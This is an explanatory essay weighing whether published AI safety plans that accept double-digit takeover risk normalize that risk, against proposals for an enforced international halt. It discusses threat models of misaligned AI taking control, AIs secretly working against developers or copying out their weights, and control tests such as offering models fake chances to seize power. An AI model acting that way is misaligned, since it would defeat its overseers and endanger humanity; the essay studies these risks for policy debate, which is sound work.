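# Do published AI safety plans that accept some takeover risk make that risk seem acceptable?

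## What are harm-reduction safety plans, and what do halt advocates want instead?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with systems that nobody has built yet, especially superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Many AI companies say they are trying to build it. Some safety researchers have responded by writing plans for what to do if nobody stops the companies. Other people in the field want governments to stop the work, and some of them also object to the plans because they think publishing them makes a very large risk look like an ordinary one.

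### Takeover risk, and where the numbers come from

The danger starts with how developers make these systems. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, shapes a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can yet look at the weights and tell what the model would do in a situation unlike its training. Researchers call the task of giving an AI the aims that people want it to have "alignment". A misaligned system with modest abilities is a nuisance, but one that can outthink its makers might take power from them and keep it.

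Takeover risk is the estimated probability that AI systems permanently take control of the world from humans. It differs slightly from the risk of extinction, though writers often conflate the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that extinction would plausibly follow a takeover. The AIs might kill people to prevent them from building rival AIs, or might wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

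All such estimates are subjective, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Forecasters consider how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve and how carefully companies will behave, then put a number on their overall judgement. Well-informed people give very different numbers, and they are often answering different questions. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction or takeover. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI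 that outperforms humans at every task.

That "supposing" matters a good deal for the plans. A 10 percent risk might mean 10 percent whatever happens, or 10 percent if governments cooperate. The plans mostly give risks that assume the world makes a particular level of effort, and a reader who ignores that assumption will badly misread them.

### Three plans for a world that keeps building

A harm-reduction plan is a safety plan whose authors assume that AI development will continue and try to lower the risk of takeover, while accepting that some risk will remain. The term comes from drug policy, where clinics give clean needles to people who will inject drugs anyway. Three such plans appeared between January 2025 and July 2026, and their authors differ mainly in how much political will they assume.

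Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) makes the most pessimistic political assumptions of these plans. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and he thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company. He imagined a company telling him that it agreed, would carry out whatever plan he gave it, and would accept a delay of three months at most. In planning his answer, he assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, no big treaty or major law would arrive in time, and alignment research would bring no breakthrough.

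Under those conditions, Hobbhahn asked for two things as a bare minimum. The company must keep the model's weights secure, so that nobody can steal them and the model cannot copy itself out. The first AI that greatly speeds up research must also not be secretly and successfully working against its makers, because the company will rely on it to do the safety research for its successors. Hobbhahn had a low opinion of this list and compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before discussing airbags and seatbelts. He wrote that a better version would state how much risk to expect and what risks to take. He also wanted the companies to publish their own detailed plans so that outsiders could criticise them.

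Hobbhahn held political will near zero. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), let it vary. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group, and he described five plans, each for a world that tries less hard than the one before:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation buys about ten years for safety work, and AI capabilities rise slowly and under control.
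- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months over its rivals and spends it on alignment, before a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AIs.
- Under Plan D, the institutions barely care, and a small team inside the company does what it can with a limited share of the computing power.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody is trying, and the most useful thing left to do is to build political will.

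In 2025, Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk ranged from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E, with the higher estimates for worlds with much less cooperation. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Critics and defenders can both quote Greenblatt accurately by choosing different figures. He weighed how likely each situation was against how dangerous it was, and advised putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

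Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast what might go wrong and reached millions of readers. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, what its authors would like to happen. They call it a recommendation, and its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

In the story, AI research is on course to produce superintelligence in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down. They count the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Research starts again in 2030 under shared rules and in full public view. In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the two countries stop scaling up and spend several years on alignment. They let development toward superintelligence resume in 2040.

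This course of events is Plan A. The authors also sketch other plans a US president might choose in 2029. They label these with letters, as Greenblatt did earlier, but the letters stand for different plans. Plan B, for instance, now means sabotaging China's AI programme. Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, compared the options in a supplement. Hamamoto (2026), a consultant, reports the figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, an AI-assisted guide to the scenario. Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which the table converts to takeover risk. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the world is to take each path.

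| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | US–China deal, mutual inspection, open research | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: Fight China | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | US rules slow American companies; no sabotage | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: Burn the lead | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
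| D: Race | Near-maximum speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 25–50% |
| S: Shut it all down | Frontier progress stops for at least a few years | no figure | no separate figure |

Lifland wrote that he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, and they vary widely even among co-authors who had just written a long scenario together and agreed on what to recommend. For Plan C, two of the six put the chance of takeover at roughly 70 percent, two at about 50 percent, one at a third, and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. For Plan D, the estimates run from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director).

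By July 2026, the authors' individual estimates of takeover risk under the best case, the new Plan A, ranged from 19 to 30 percent, as Hamamoto reports them. The 19 is Greenblatt's, according to *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, and is up from 7 percent nine months earlier, while his estimate for Plan D has stayed at about 45 percent. Some of the rise may come from a change in what was being estimated, since the two Plan As are not identical and the CeSIA essay seems to treat the older figure as one for a near-ideal version. His 19 percent for Plan A is also oddly close to his 20 percent for Plan C, which suggests that the authors made different assumptions in different parts of the document about how well people would carry out each plan. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' write-up of a podcast interview from late July 2026,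 Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. The description of these plans as leaving a risk of ten percent or more therefore fits every option in *AI 2040* that has a figure, but not Greenblatt's Plan A of 2025.

The ranking of the plans by risk has held up better than the risk estimates themselves. In both documents, risk rises as cooperation falls, mainly because there is less time. Lifland expects the gap between the first AI that fully automates coding and the first AI capable of taking over to last about six years under Plan A and about one under Plan D. He estimates a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. Avoiding takeover would not guarantee a good result. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42 percent chance of a great future, and he and his co-authors worry that a president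 or chief executive with obedient AIs could become a dictator.

Plan A of *AI 2040* is a borderline case of harm reduction because it includes a worldwide pause in training, and 80,000 Hours notes that the 2035 pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Axios' *First look* (2026), which first reported the scenario, reduced its prescription to slowing everything down. The plan still fits the definition because its authors intend to reach superintelligence and expect a substantial risk to remain when they do.

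The head of CeSIA objects that harm-reduction planning treats political will as fixed when people could be working to change it. That is a little unfair to Greenblatt, whose advice for Plan E is to try to increase political will. But harm-reduction planners do start from the will that exists and ask what to do given it, while halt advocates start from the policy they think would be right and then try to create the will for it.

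### What a halt would involve

A halt is an enforced international stop to developing more capable AI, lasting until someone can show that going further is safe. Halt advocates want one now. They include the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit where Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty.

Their agreement begins with the United States and China, because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others continued, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition, offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and sanction those that refused.

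Coalition members would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing models.

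A limit like this does little unless violations can be detected. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because those would let people build more dangerous systems with fewer operations. This restriction is probably the most intrusive part of the scheme, and the MIRI team models it on existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

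All this might last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would take losses, and governments would gain some powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and because they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. They compare AI with fields such as nuclear power, where society insists on strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

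Plan S of *AI 2040* is close to this proposal, and the scenario's writers are not hostile to it. One of them, replying to a reader under the AI Futures Project announcement, wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". *AI 2040* still recommends Plan A, mainly because its writers expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race, with less safety research done in the meantime. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives the reasons for not going slower. Arms-control deals have a patchy record. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would probably miss about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips, enough for a secret project to become dangerous after a decade or more. Hardware and methods also keep improving, so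 a university's computers might one day be enough for such a project.

Nate Soares of MIRI sees a different weak point. In a reaction reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says that he and the scenario's writers agree on quite a lot, but that people working on alignment with AI help would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks Plan A's best use might be to turn up evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on how long a deal between the United States and China could hold and how hard alignment is. People who think treaties are fragile and alignment is merely difficult will lean towards Plan A, while those who think alignment is far beyond present methods will see little benefit in a careful ten-year approach to it.

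### The Overton window and anchoring

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Arguments about how to create it often invoke the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. People who use the idea usually conclude that public argument moves the window first and politicians follow. The head of CeSIA applies this to his own side, warning that advocates who avoid the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" in front of officials keep the window where it is.

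Anchoring is a psychological term for the way a number people have just seen influences their later estimates or judgements. A lawmaker might find a 7 percent risk of takeover reassuring after reading that the present course carries a 45 percent risk, but appalling after a briefing on reactor safety.

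## How is publishing such a plan supposed to change what risk counts as acceptable?

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument that a safety plan with a double-digit takeover risk makes that risk easier to accept. Halt advocates have made most of the argument's individual points, but usually while criticising something else, such as company safety policies, timid lobbying or donors' habits. Applying their remarks to harm-reduction plans takes some guesswork, and at a few points the argument goes further than anything they have published.

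### The texts behind the objection

The most useful of these texts is an October 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. When they discussed a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians, people kept telling the pair that stopping would be best but was infeasible, and that they would therefore ask for something feasible instead. These people thought that if they made an extreme demand, others would stop listening to their feasible one, so they kept quiet about it while avoiding outright lies.

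Leahy and Alfour think this caution creates the obstacle that cautious people are trying to get around. They tell people who feel constrained by the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window". The mechanism, which they leave partly unstated, is that politicians judge which demands are extreme by what experts ask for. If experts who would privately like a stop ask in public for less, politicians conclude that hardly any expert wants a stop, and anyone who does ask for one faces worse consequences.

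They said they heard the results in meetings, where people repeatedly told them that they were in a minority, that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop building more capable models, and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They were most directly criticizing responsible scaling policies, in which developers publicly commit to add safeguards, or to stop, when their models reach stated levels of capability.

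Much of the essay is an accusation of lying, which fits harm-reduction plans badly because it is aimed at people who want a halt and hide it. Greenblatt, Lifland and their co-authors publish their risk estimates and are open about the merits of a shutdown. One commenter on the essay wrote that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't conceal the preference. Another asked whether most people at the criticised organisations believed that a stop was right, and feared that Leahy and Alfour would mistake ordinary disagreement for secret dishonesty. But the argument about the window doesn't depend on anyone lying, because a completely candid plan could still leave politicians thinking that responsible experts want to carry on.

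In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares, of MIRI, considers what listeners infer from the size of a demand. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it. He thinks politicians find it "fishy" when people who say everyone is going to die propose annual reports, and decide that the bill must be about something else. A friend of his who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

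His better evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which does not soften its message. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. It is also much easier to praise a book than to vote to close an industry.

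Someone might apply this reasoning to harm-reduction plans and say that following a 28 percent chance of takeover with a timetable sounds wrong in the same way as requesting annual reports. They might argue that a risk that high warrants an emergency response, while a timetable suggests a difficult engineering project. Soares has not said this, and most of the planners would pass the test he offers in reply to commenters, which is whether a speaker has plainly named the key issue and said how dire they think it is. He even counts it as courageous when a developer says that every AI company should ideally be shut down but that it is building anyway because it expects to do better than the next one.

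Soares, the best-known halt advocate, also had an obvious occasion to complain of normalization, the process by which people come to treat a once intolerable risk as ordinary. When *AI 2040*, the best-known plan, came out, he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and said that attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal". He had doubts about the plan but did not say that publishing it would do harm. Even so, the objection may well be common in conversation among halt advocates.

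### Making it respectable to build at high risk

One version of the objection is that such a plan widens the range of positions that seem sensible. Researchers known for worrying about AI publish a plan in which companies keep building at a 20 or 50 percent risk of takeover. Journalists, political staff and company employees hear that serious people treat this as one option among several. A politician can then support building with safeguards and feel moderate, because the same researchers have described a reckless race at one extreme and a total shutdown at the other.

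The doubtful step is the assumption that politicians will adopt experts' sense of acceptable risk. Building AI at high risk was respectable well before anyone wrote these plans, because several companies were already doing it and their chief executives were quoting alarming odds. A plan can add to that only if politicians judge what is extreme more by what independent researchers say than by what companies, party leaders or voters say. A halt advocate could reply that politicians discount what companies say and trust people without a commercial interest. That is plausible, but the most direct evidence for it is Leahy and Alfour's account of their own meetings, which concerned company policies in 2023.

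Maxime Fournes, writing for PauseAI, reports the same process among researchers. Fournes says that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, deliberately keep some distance from the group's campaigns to protect a middle-ground position, and thinks this hides some of the support for a pause. Detailed harm-reduction plans presumably make that position more comfortable to hold, although Fournes doesn't mention them.

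Some policymakers reportedly read these documents, although the usual reply is that few do. Soares reports that Vice President J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*. In a forum thread about the AI Futures Project scenario, one reader wondered who it was for, since politicians neither know nor care about acausal trade (in decision theory, bargaining between parties who cannot communicate). Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read it and that it makes its writers more likely to be hired as advisers. He doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo if the AI Futures Project had not published *AI 2027*.

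So a small readership can include people who make policy. But *AI 2027* was a forecast of catastrophe, and Vance does not seem to have concluded from it that the risk was tolerable. When an interviewer asked him shortly afterwards whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Everyone else learns about a plan second-hand. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicts that most people will reduce the scenario to a few sentences, beginning with "We should slow down AI development" and the need for a deal with China. News outlets summarized it differently. Axios told its readers that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, so someone who read only that version might conclude that a permanent stop is impossible. Semafor described a call by prominent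 forecasters for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

People hostile to regulation mostly read Plan A as a call to stop AI development. One commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* feared that a "temporary" pause would give Luddites a way to shut AI down for good. The writer Ramez Naam called the plan's restrictions "a recipe for authoritarianism". Both treated Plan A as an extreme proposal. If many politicians see it the same way, publishing it probably moves the Overton window towards a halt, because a halt would then seem only slightly more extreme than Plan A.

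Halt advocates also have less to complain about than they had in 2023, because the Overton window has recently moved their way. Holly Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, both technically and politically. Barely three years later, she describes the idea as zooming through the Overton window. Elmore campaigns for a pause and has reasons to talk up its momentum. But if she is right, the window moved her way during the same period in which Hobbhahn, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project published their plans. It might have moved further without those plans, but they did not stop it.

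### Turning an estimate into a standard

Another worry is that companies will treat a planner's estimate as a target. Executives and legislative staff might hear of a figure such as Greenblatt's 20 percent takeover risk for Plan C, or more likely of the precautions it assumes. A company could then adopt those precautions and tell lawmakers that it has done what independent experts recommend. Lacking a better standard, lawmakers might write the same precautions into law, and nobody would press for a lower risk.

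No halt advocate seems to have explained how publishing an estimate of takeover risk would change what risk counts as acceptable. Leahy and Alfour come closest when they complain that companies use scaling policies to make continued building look safe, but those policies contain promises about what the companies will do, not estimates of how likely a takeover is.

A takeover estimate would make a very poor standard because, unlike the lead in drinking water, takeover risk can't be measured. Nobody can determine whether a company's risk is 15 percent or 25, and even *AI 2040*'s own co-authors disagree widely. A company could still use the number loosely, by saying that its risk must be lower than the 20 percent that experts were prepared to plan for. Precautions are much easier to copy. Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements are specific enough that a company could adopt them as its official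 safety policy and do nothing more.

Copying Hobbhahn's list would do harm only if the company would otherwise have held itself to a higher standard. If its safety team currently gets little computing power and has little influence, copying the list is an improvement. People who make this objection therefore need an example of an executive or lawmaker who was ready to insist on a far smaller risk but accepted a larger one after seeing a plan.

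In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says he wants people to use the plan as a minimum standard when they judge politicians' proposals. Voters could then reject anything weaker, but politicians who met the standard could also claim they had done enough. For now, the first effect seems more likely to matter, because current practice is far below Plan A's standard.

A frank risk figure might also frighten people instead of giving them a target. Leahy and Alfour were evidently counting on this when they wanted two influential organisations, the research group ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy, to issue a press release. It would have said that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, and that otherwise there was a more than 10 percent chance of everyone dying. That figure is lower than most of the risks in the harm-reduction plans, so halt advocates can't easily object to the plans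 for publishing a number. They object because the plans go on to describe how to proceed, whereas the press release would have demanded a stop.

It is unclear whether such numbers frighten people. Elmore points to a former White House AI czar who used to say that the government should "let the private sector cook". In June 2026 he shared an opinion piece, with the comment "Yes", arguing that if the dire warnings from AI executives are true, development should stop immediately. Elmore thinks he had changed his mind, but he may equally have meant that the executives don't believe their own warnings.

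*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a clearer result. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The trial compared kinds of harm, not probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a figure of 20 percent reassures people. But it suggests that campaigners shouldn't rely on the figure to motivate them.

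Readers may also ignore a lowish number. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that people constantly hear that some unlikely disaster deserves attention because its consequences would be so large, and that they learn to tune such claims out. Soares agreed that such arguments do a lot of damage and said that hardly anyone who has studied AI risk thinks the danger is tiny. He added that people who give a low chance of disaster because they expect humanity to change course should still say that humanity is now heading for disaster. This caution applies well to the planners. Greenblatt gave that warning in 2025, but anyone who quotes only his 7 percent for Plan A leaves it out.

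### Making a halt look unnecessary

The most intuitive version of the objection is that people won't accept a halt if they think experts already have a plan for managing without one. Leahy and Alfour state the inference almost outright: if there is an acceptable way to continue, and continuing is easier, then people should continue. A president's adviser might hear that safety researchers have worked out how to handle superintelligence and advise against a treaty as an expensive precaution, without looking at the remaining risk.

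At least one plan author has publicly worried about this. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes two ways of giving an AI good goals with little extra burden on the developer (the "low taxes" of the title). The writer put the chance of doom at roughly 50 percent even if the plans were as promising as they seemed, and admitted that untested plans are "an excuse for capabilities to progress at full speed ahead". The writer published the essay anyway, because they thought honesty with colleagues was important and that effective, low-tax methods would reduce the need for coordination that might prove impossible. Reducing that need is a great benefit if the methods work, but if they don't, people will have given up on coordination without gaining a safe alternative.

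Some plans are more likely than others to make readers think drastic political action is unnecessary. A technical method that takes few resources may suggest that governments can stay out of it, and so, to a lesser degree, may a plan that one company could carry out alone. Plan A of *AI 2040* depends on a treaty, and its supporters argue for it by pointing out how badly things would probably go without one. A reader who concludes from it that no drastic political action is necessary has misunderstood it, but might still conclude that a full halt is more than the situation requires.

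The objection also holds only if some decision-makers rejected a halt because they believed in a plan, and the reasons people give in public are mostly different. Vance worried about China, as did Senator Ted Cruz, whom Soares quotes as saying that regulation would set America behind in the race. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection from critics of *AI 2040* was that superintelligence isn't coming soon. One of those critics, Maxwell Tabarrok, did argue that alignment is going well enough, but he expected companies to solve it because customers want well-behaved AI. None of these people needed a harm-reduction plan to reach their view. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, though, and a politician privately reassured by an expert plan might still prefer to talk about China.

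Halt advocates also write plans for several possible futures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls for more such plans and describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest yet published. They describe four scenarios, explain how the world might reach a good outcome in each, and conclude that a halt is the best strategy. If describing a way to survive without a halt were enough to make halting look unnecessary, their report would have that effect too. The objection makes more sense against plans that rank continued building above a halt, as *AI 2040* does, or that don't include a halt as an option, like Greenblatt's five plans of 2025.

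Alfour has since described a different route to the same result, one that doesn't require politicians to read anything. He started the main campaign of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argues that the community keeps inventing respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about that risk. Engineers can join a company's safety team, policy specialists can join a think tank that never mentions extinction, and donors can fund either. While he was raising money, people often asked him why he didn't run one of these less problematic projects instead. He doesn't list harm-reduction plans among the alternatives, but they would fit, since they give talented people a useful and uncontroversial way to spend several years.

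This seems the most believable form of the worry, because safety researchers and their funders are the people who certainly read the plans. It still assumes that the time and money would otherwise have gone to campaigning for a halt, and that the campaigning would have achieved more. Alfour's evidence for the second assumption is that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and 112 of them backed its campaign. A commenter counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The commenter also searched for statements on AI by five of them and found one who had spoken about superintelligence.

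Alfour also says that most of the lawmakers his group meets have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. He says this to criticise organisations that avoid the subject. But lawmakers who have never heard of the danger can't have been reassured by a plan for surviving it, so it is hard to blame the plans for how little those lawmakers have done so far.

### What open demands for a halt might cost

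All three versions assume that safety researchers would do more good by calling openly for a halt. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. Leicht was responding to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction.

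He first doubts that the bill has the votes, because its sympathisers come from the populist left and right, and earlier ideas that appealed to both, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law. Moderate lawmakers distrust bills with that backing, and condemning a pause is the easiest way for them to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to technology or growth. Safety advocates who want a modest reporting law could also suffer if opponents can quote their earlier support for a pause.

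Supporters of a pause often answer that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Leicht replies that this requires moderates who share the radicals' aims but propose gentler means, and he can't find any. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman did not offer a softer version of the bill. Within hours, moderates were calling the bill "idiocy" and "China First".

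Leicht also argues that while a weakened climate law still cuts some emissions, a pause that binds only the United States might send chips, money and talent to countries with less democratic control over AI. The international treaty is the hard part, so politicians facing an election would be tempted to pass the domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later. MIRI's researchers share this worry about a pause by one country. Greenblatt, by contrast, has claimed that partial or badly executed versions of Plan A would still help. Politicians dilute nearly everything, so if both he and Leicht are right, publishing a milder plan is safer than campaigning for a halt.

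Leicht is much more optimistic than the people he is trying to persuade. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected and doesn't want to "reshuffle the deck". Someone who expects the present course to end in takeover has less to lose from a failed gamble. His political evidence is also thin, since it is mostly the first reactions to one bill about data centres. Those reactions also fit Leahy and Alfour's account. Leicht thinks moderates attacked the bill because a pause is a radical demand, while Leahy and Alfour would say it looks radical only because so few safety researchers have been willing to ask for one.

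## Do the authors of the plans call the risk acceptable?

The objection assumes that people who plan around a 10 or 20 percent chance of takeover have to some extent accepted it. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, wrote in 2023 that he more or less had. He had given a conference talk on the current plan for aligning very powerful AI, and when he published the transcript, he added a preface regretting the talk's tone.

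### Shlegeris's preface

The talk was about an imaginary company close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world. If the company holds back, somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its own AI as freely as it can, that AI may take over. Shlegeris was looking for a tolerable course between the two. He suggested having AIs help people check other AIs' work, and giving models fake chances to seize power to see whether they took them. In the preface he put the chance of takeover at 10 to 20 percent if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed such AI within ten years.

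He called it "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose that much risk on the world unilaterally. The benefits of advanced AI might be huge, but he didn't think getting them a decade earlier justified a risk of this size. He wished he had told the audience that humanity deserved a better plan, and that a company in this position should work hard to find an alternative to deploying its dangerous models.

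He wrote that he had described the plan so calmly mostly because he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover is. His estimate used to be far higher, so the new one felt "pretty chill and low". He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic than he was, and had slipped into defending plans as more promising than they looked. And he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they ended up in, and keeping them out of a desperate one as someone else's job, so he seldom thought about how bad a desperate situation would be.

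This is a very direct report of normalization. Shlegeris had made the estimate himself and cared enough about the subject to work on it full time, but he still stopped finding the number alarming, so expertise evidently doesn't protect people from normalization.

But Shlegeris's starting point was unusual, because he had come down from a higher estimate and many of the people he argued with still held higher ones. A senator who has never thought about AI takeover presumably starts near zero, so 15 percent should be a shock. The readers most likely to share Shlegeris's experience are other safety researchers, and perhaps anyone who sees the 28 percent for *AI 2040*'s Plan A just after the 75 percent for its Plan D. He also attributes the change to his earlier estimates, the people around him and the way he mentally divided up the work, not to any published plan. People are often wrong about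 why their feelings changed, and one man's recollection can't show how common the experience is.

He also recovered from it, mostly by talking to Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. Plans like the one in his talk probably weren't robust enough to meet the standards Barnes wanted. Greenblatt was working with him at the time on a more detailed proposal for aligning powerful models. That is weak evidence against the idea that this kind of planning dulls everyone's judgement.

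Shlegeris then became more hopeful that companies would be careful, and thought it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for enough coordination to reduce the overall risk to about 1 percent, instead of settling for about 10. Companies could take a decade to automate research and development instead of a year, and they could produce much better arguments that their AIs were safe. He didn't withdraw the plan, though. He thought something even riskier than the plan would probably happen, and still considered it worth getting developers to do at least this well.

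None of the later plans has an estimated risk near 1 percent. The lowest estimate is 7 percent, for Greenblatt's Plan A of 2025. Plan A of *AI 2040* includes roughly the slow decade that Shlegeris wanted, but its estimated risk is still 19 to 30 percent. A halt advocate might take these higher figures as a sign that standards have slipped. They could equally mean that the planners now think alignment is harder or governments are clumsier, because the figures are forecasts, whereas Shlegeris's 1 percent was a goal.

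### Predicting, advising and endorsing

Holden Karnofsky's essay "Success without dignity" (2023) is a forecast that a hasty reader could mistake for reassurance. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, imagined a world in which the groups working to prevent AI takeover stop growing in size or influence and nobody has a surprising insight. He argued that humanity would still have a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover, and in a footnote he put that at something like more than 10 percent. A person could therefore agree with the essay and think that the risk of takeover in such a world is nearly 90 percent.

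Karnofsky thought that AIs of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, and that companies might catch many failures with fairly simple measures, such as training one AI to argue that another is dangerous. Once trustworthy AIs greatly outnumbered untrustworthy ones, they could do alignment research, fix security holes, or help demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments acted. He expected society to handle the problem badly, but he thought most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and that a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. He stressed that he wasn't telling anyone to relax, because extra effort is worth more when things could go either way than when disaster is nearly certain.

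Karnofsky was predicting how likely an outcome is. Hobbhahn was writing for a company that would accept at most three months' delay, so he was advising someone who had already refused the better options on what to do instead. Endorsing a plan is different, because it means believing that people ought to follow it, knowing the risk, when they could do something else.

A doctor might estimate a patient's chances without surgery, help a patient who refuses surgery choose a drug, or recommend the drug over surgery. The patient knows which of these the doctor did. A relative who later finds the prescription doesn't, and could reasonably conclude that the doctor thought surgery unnecessary. Most people who hear about a safety plan are like the relative, in that they don't know which of these the plan was meant to do.

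*AI 2040* is harder to classify than Hobbhahn's plan. Its authors call it a recommendation and endorse Plan A, though the president in their scenario is free to choose a shutdown. They therefore can't say they were advising someone who had refused that stronger measure. Still, they don't seem to regard Plan A's risk as tolerable. The 80,000 Hours summary of the Kokotajlo interview quotes the phrase "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and adds that he thinks every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo also said that, all things considered, he does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

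Lifland likewise argues for Plan A over a shutdown mainly on the grounds that Plan A is safer. He puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause will collapse, or lose much of its effect, at 35 to 40 percent within five years, with wide error bars. If the chance of failure stayed that high for another five years, the deal would have only about a 36 to 42 percent chance of lasting the decade that Plan A takes. Lifland therefore wants to use the time while the deal lasts. If it breaks down after three years, researchers under Plan A will have had three years of help from improving AIs, much more help than they would have had under a shutdown.

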